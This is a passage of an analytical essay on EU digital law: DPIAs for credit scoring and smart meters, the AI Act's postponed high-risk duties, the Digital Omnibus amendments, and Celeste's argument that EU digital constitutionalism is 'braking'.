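The GDPR requires a bank in any member state to carry out a DPIA if it uses an AI system to score loan applicants, because the system evaluates people automatically and the result can decide whether they get credit. According to the project's interactive table, *Annex III index*, authorities in Cyprus, France, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Slovenia expressly list creditworthiness checks. Spain is not among them, but a bank there still needs a DPIA, so the differences between national lists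 hardly matter in this case.

Annex III lists credit scoring as high-risk, except when its purpose is to detect financial fraud. Because scoring profiles people, the provider can't exempt the system from the high-risk category. Once the postponed high-risk duties apply, a bank that uses such a system will also have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), even though it is a private company. Its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) should already have examined whether, for example, using postcodes puts an ethnic minority at a disadvantage. The FRIA would also cover who at the bank oversees the scores and how a rejected applicant can complain.

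The applicant can see and correct her data under the GDPR, and ask under the AI Act what part the score played in the refusal. Article 22 of the GDPR may also help her, since the Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

An electricity company might use AI to prevent overloads on its network, with data from smart meters, which record each household's consumption at short intervals. This system is probably high-risk, because Annex III covers safety components in the supply of electricity. A system that uses the same readings only to forecast demand and set prices is not a safety component. Even for the safety system, the company does not have to carry out a FRIA, because Article 27 excludes critical infrastructure, as does Article 86.

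Whether the system needs a DPIA is harder to settle. If it uses only the total load on each street, it may involve no personal data and so need no DPIA, but household readings can reveal when people get up, go out and go to bed. Rintamäki and colleagues name Hungary, Poland and Romania as the countries whose lists mention smart meters, but show seven in their table of conditions. The project's website also gives conflicting answers on whether the GDPR and the EDPB guidelines require a DPIA in this case.

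The GDPR doesn't mention smart meters, so the company has to work out for itself whether it needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Under the EDPB guidelines, two risk factors are usually enough to require one. Readings from a million homes are clearly large-scale, and collecting them every few minutes looks like systematic monitoring. The company should therefore probably carry out a DPIA wherever it operates in the EU.

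Leaving infrastructure out of Article 27 makes sense if the main danger is a blackout, but less so if the system chooses which homes to disconnect during a shortage and one of them belongs to a man who depends on a dialysis machine. The provider must still manage risks to health and rights, but neither Article 27 nor Article 86 helps him. A DPIA is the assessment most likely to consider his situation, and the company would have to do one because of how it uses his data, regardless of the system's risk class.

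### One list for Europe?

Rintamäki and colleagues conclude that the EU needs to harmonise the use of DPIAs with the AI Act's high-risk areas, and that the authorities responsible for the two laws need to cooperate. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution* says that national authorities accept different kinds of DPIA, but that this matters only to organisations that process a lot of data in several countries. It says similar differences between FRIAs could do more damage, because companies sell AI products across the whole single market.

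Harmonisation could mean giving every country the same list of conditions, which seems sensible because a meter reveals the same things about a family in Warsaw as in Valletta. It could also mean making Annex III the test for a DPIA. That would be a mistake if it replaced the GDPR's general test, because uses such as car insurance would no longer need a DPIA. A better solution would be a common list that includes every Annex III use of personal data and leaves the general test in place. This would add little work, since most of these uses already need a DPIA.

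A common list would make it harder for national authorities to react to new technology without waiting for each other, as they can now. In the draft, only one authority lists neurotechnology, and only one lists digital twins, which are detailed computer models of real things or people. An EU-wide list might extend such entries to all member states or drop them.

The Commission has proposed such a list in the data part of the Digital Omnibus. The EDPB would prepare a single EU-wide framework to replace the national lists, and the Commission would adopt it, according to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*. The proposal also includes a common template and method for DPIAs. The EDPB has already adopted a template and opened it for consultation, according to Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*.

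In February 2026 the EDPB issued a joint opinion with the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data. They welcome the harmonisation, Lexgo reports, but want the EDPB to be in charge of it. Under the proposal, the Commission could review the EDPB's documents before adopting them. The Charter requires an independent authority to supervise data protection, but the Commission is a political body that wants the Omnibus to make Europe more competitive. The Commission can already amend Annex III. If it also had the final say on the DPIA list, it would have considerable influence over which uses of technology receive close scrutiny under both laws.

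The change is not yet law. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position in October 2026. Negotiations can begin only when Parliament settles its own position, which KIberblick expects in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The national lists continue to apply until the Council, Parliament and Commission agree on a text and it takes effect.

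## What does Celeste find missing or under threat in EU digital law?

The plan for a common DPIA list is part of a wider effort to simplify EU digital law, and Celeste worries about the direction of that effort. *A 'Braking' of EU Digital Constitutionalism* (Celeste, 2025), a blog post for his university's law and technology group, argues that the EU spent a decade building fundamental rights into laws such as the GDPR and is now losing momentum. The news site PYMNTS published a summary of the post on 21 November 2025, two days after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. Events in the year since then provide a test of his diagnosis.

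### Two brakes

The pressure inside the EU comes from people who think its rules are too complicated and hold back innovation. They often cite a 2024 report on competitiveness that Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the Commission. Draghi counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. In the PYMNTS summary, Celeste links such criticism to a fear that "actification", the EU's habit of passing large digital Acts, has become "hectic-fication".

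Draghi went further in a 2025 speech. As Bieker and Nolan recount on the law blog Verfassungsblog (2026), he called for a "radical simplification of the GDPR", especially for training AI models, and for a pause in applying the AI Act "until we better understand the drawbacks". They note that he meant the drawbacks of regulation, not the known problems of using high-risk AI in areas such as healthcare.

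The external pressure comes from the United States. Celeste describes a "weaponisation" of EU digital rules under President Trump's second administration, in which laws such as the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online platforms, become bargaining chips in wider negotiations. Examples soon followed. On 24 November 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told the EU to reconsider its digital rules if it wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. In December the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA.

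Celeste partly accepts the complaint that EU digital law is too complex. In *Regulation vs Innovation*, an editorial for the *European Journal of Law and Technology*, Celeste and Nair (2025) write that the law has become so complex that it "now risks hindering the very innovation it seeks to govern". They welcome the Commission's plan to merge several data laws into one and its update of the "prehistoric" rules on cookies.

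Neither brake accounts for party politics. *EU digital policy in 2025* (2026), published by FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democrats, cites a possible majority of the centre right and far right in the European Parliament alongside Trump's return. Voters elected this Parliament in June 2024, after its predecessor had approved the AI Act. It might have wanted to revise some of the laws it inherited even without Draghi or Trump.

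### The AI Act after the Omnibus

The EU institutions reached a deal on the AI part of the Omnibus on 7 May 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a few days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), by a group that campaigns for civil society organisations, calls the result a rollback of fundamental rights, though it adds that many of the worst proposals failed. These are the main changes:

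| | The Act as adopted in 2024 | After the Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy of staff | Providers and deployers must take measures to ensure a sufficient level | They must support literacy but need not guarantee a result |
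| Listed systems that providers exempt from the high-risk category | Public registration, with reasons | Public registration, without the reasons or the countries where the system is in use |
| Use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias | High-risk systems | All AI systems |
| AI safety components in machinery | Covered by the Act | Covered by machinery law instead |
| Simplified compliance | Small and medium-sized companies | Also companies with up to about 750 employees |
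| "Nudification" apps | No specific ban | Banned |

The postponement looks like the pause Draghi asked for, but it also had a practical cause. McNamara (2026), an Irish MEP who helped negotiate the deal, explains in *Ireland's digital moment* that the standards bodies were not going to finish the technical standards by August 2026, so companies would have had to comply without the standards meant to show them how. He remains suspicious of omnibus laws, which he thinks can quietly erode protections, and notes that this one came without an impact assessment.

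The Commission had wanted to tie the start date to the availability of standards and guidance (De Gregorio and Ruschemeier, 2026, *From a Right-Based Approach to Competitiveness*). The final law instead sets fixed dates, which is better for the rule of law because people can know in advance when their protection begins.

Still, the delay will have effects long after 2027. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt unless the provider substantially modifies it, so ECNL expects providers to rush systems out before then. The 2024 text requires systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030, which would eventually help the woman whose benefit claim an agency refused, but it sets no such deadline for private employers. A company could buy a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027 and use it unmodified for years without the high-risk duties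 applying.

The delay in standards can't explain the other cuts. The Commission proposed that providers who exempt their own systems from the high-risk category should no longer have to register them. Parliament and the Council kept the registration requirement but removed the provider's reasons for the exemption from the public database. A journalist can now find out that a company has exempted its welfare software, but not why. The provider must still write down its reasons for the authorities, so the change saves it almost no work.

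The weaker duty on AI literacy is the only change to the Act that Celeste and Nair call alarming. They describe it as a reduction in member states' obligations, which is not quite right, because the 2024 Act put the duty on providers and deployers. The Commission wanted to remove that duty and have the Commission and member states encourage AI literacy instead. The final version keeps a softer duty on companies.

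Even so, Celeste and Nair have reason to worry, because human oversight achieves little if the overseer doesn't understand the system. ECNL fears that staff will lack the skill or confidence to challenge it. A separate requirement that deployers of high-risk systems assign competent overseers reduces this risk, but it is one of the postponed duties.

However, the deal keeps the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some companies wanted to abolish. ECNL says there was also a risk that the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) would in effect replace it. Deployers may now refer to their DPIA instead of repeating it.

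The other is the ban on nudification apps, which McNamara describes as AI systems for removing the clothes from images of real, identifiable people, mostly women and girls. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026), the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Of all the changes, it best fits the idea of dignity that Celeste and De Gregorio found in the GDPR, because such an app turns a person into an object for someone else's use.

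### Article 22 and the other GDPR amendments

The proposed changes to the GDPR matter more for Celeste's theory, because he and De Gregorio used Article 22 as the basis for their argument about ordinary laws with a constitutional function. The Commission proposed to rewrite that article's ban on fully automated decisions as a permission, with the existing exceptions to the ban becoming the conditions for the permission. It also wanted to specify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

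The first change is partly symbolic, since by itself it would add no new exceptions. The second would have had more effect, because an online lender that could easily employ loan officers would no longer have to explain why only an automated decision would work. The Commission's wording would have widened the contract exception, which was already the hardest part of Article 22 to reconcile with dignity. The proposal would not have changed the right to human intervention, on which Celeste and De Gregorio's defence of the article mostly depends.

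Member states soon moved away from the Commission's version. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early Council compromise appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a recital in a later draft restated the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions. White mentions no change to Article 22 in reporting on the position that the Council agreed in October 2026. The existing article still applies, but it could change while the wider Omnibus is pending.

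Celeste and Nair concentrate on two other amendments and do not discuss Article 22. One of the two would limit people's right of access to their data to purposes connected with data protection. At present, someone who has lost her job can ask her employer for her data and use it in a claim for unfair dismissal. Celeste and Nair warn that the limit could undermine this routine use of the right in legal disputes. Such a loss would weaken due process, because it is hard to contest a decision without evidence, and the AI Act's right to an explanation covers only some AI systems.

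The other amendment would change the definition of personal data. Under the Commission's proposal, information would not count as personal data for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another company could. De Gregorio and Ruschemeier object that the Commission took one element from a 2025 ruling of the Court of Justice and ignored the rest of the Court's case law. They fear that companies could divide the processing among themselves so that none of them appears responsible.

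ECNL points out that the new definition of personal data could also weaken the AI Act. The rule that keeps profiling systems in the high-risk category takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, where it means evaluating people using their personal data. If the data no longer counted as personal, the provider could say it wasn't profiling anyone. The Council's position would prevent this by keeping the current definition of personal data.

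On AI training, however, the Council has kept more of the Commission's plan. The Commission wanted to let AI developers use personal data without consent, on the ground of their "legitimate interest". People would have an unconditional right to object, but De Gregorio and Ruschemeier doubt that it would work, since a person's data is hard to extract from a trained model. Developers would also have to remove sensitive data, such as health records, unless this took disproportionate effort. In that case they could keep the data if they prevented the system from revealing them.

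White reports that the Council added safeguards on sensitive data and clarified the legal ground for training. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb still condemns the Council's version as "digital expropriation" and says it creates massive loopholes for AI.

### Retreat or expansion?

De Gregorio, who has written with Celeste about the GDPR, and Hannah Ruschemeier agree that the Omnibus is a deregulatory turn. They note that omnibus laws make up over half of the Commission's proposals for 2026, and that the staff document on the GDPR amendments discusses costs to business but not fundamental rights. But they do not think the Commission is only deregulating, because it is also pursuing new legislation, including a Digital Networks Act and possibly a Digital Fairness Act, and the Omnibus does not touch the DSA. They expect the combination of deregulation and new legislation to make the law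 even more convoluted.

The nudification ban supports their reading, because the EU added it through a law meant to simplify the rules. "Braking" describes what happened to the high-risk duties well, but it is a poor description of EU digital policy as a whole.

Of Celeste's two brakes, domestic worries about competitiveness seem so far to have changed more legislation than American threats have. The EU has reopened the GDPR and the AI Act, the laws Draghi singled out, but the Omnibus leaves alone the DSA, Celeste's example of a bargaining chip. *Unpacking the Politics of the EU's €120M Fine of Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million in December 2025, in its first decision that a company had failed to comply with the DSA. The comparison has limits, because threats may delay investigations without changing any statute, and American companies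 lobby on the GDPR too.

De Gregorio and Ruschemeier want the EU to stop rewriting its rules and concentrate on enforcing them, with better coordination and stronger supervisory bodies. *Thrown under the omnibus*, published by the foreign policy think tank ECFR, also argues that weak enforcement is the real flaw in EU digital policy. This is good advice for an established law like the GDPR, but less useful for the AI Act's high-risk rules, which regulators can't enforce before December 2027. For those rules, the EU has to prioritise finishing the standards and getting national authorities ready, or it will face the same argument for delay again.

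### Simplification and sovereignty

Celeste responds to the internal brake by treating simplification as streamlining and clarifying the law while keeping its protections. The Commission says much the same. Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, reports that Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection, said in November 2026 that simplification "does not mean deregulation". If both accept this principle, it can't settle their differences over particular amendments.

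Under Celeste and Nair's more demanding test, a successful Omnibus must consolidate obligations, make them clearer and reduce the cost of compliance without compromising basic protections. They do not apply this test to the final AI deal, but two of its changes are fairly easy to judge. Letting a deployer refer to an existing DPIA passes, because it removes duplicated work and the deployer must still assess the effects on fundamental rights. Removing the reasons from the public register fails, because it makes scrutiny harder and saves very little. The machinery exemption is harder to judge. It removes an overlap between two laws, but ECNL doubts that machinery law alone is sufficient.

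The complexity argument is stronger when it is based on the Charter, which protects the freedom to conduct a business as well as privacy and data protection. Overlapping laws can discourage investment, so lawmakers could treat simplification as a matter of balancing these rights. This is compatible with Celeste's approach, but someone has to set out which rights an amendment would affect and by how much, and the Commission did not do this for the Omnibus. ECNL adds that the Commission invited mainly companies to its preparatory meetings and did not consult the AI Act's advisory forum, which still did not exist in May 2026.

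To counter the external brake, Celeste proposes stronger digital sovereignty, which broadly means Europe's ability to decide for itself how technology operates there. He had already linked sovereignty to protecting rights in his chapter on the European Declaration on Digital Rights. In the "Braking" post, he presents it as a way to preserve fundamental rights and an open Europe, and says it should not become protectionism.

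Others invoke sovereignty to argue for weaker rules. De Gregorio and Ruschemeier observe that calls for digital sovereignty seem to come mainly from a belief that strict regulation puts European firms at a disadvantage. Even policies that protect rights can be hard to distinguish from protectionism. If a government requires hospitals to store patient records with European cloud companies, it makes the records harder for American authorities to obtain, but it also shields those companies from American competitors. One way to separate the two aims is to ask whether a foreign company could win the contract by offering equally good protection.

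In discussing sovereignty, Celeste also comes closest to Terzis's question about who owns the infrastructure. If Europe depends on American data centres, it may find even well-drafted rules hard to enforce.

Celeste's other interests may lead him to further criticisms. Dublin City University lists sustainability among his specialisms, but he and Nair do not raise the environmental cost of AI in their editorial. The Digital Constitutionalism Network reports that he joined two panels in December 2025, one at Sciences Po in Paris on whether digital constitutionalism is "a new avenue or a dead end for fundamental values", and another on AI and its business applications. For the second panel, the Network gives the theme but attributes no particular criticism of the AI Act to him.
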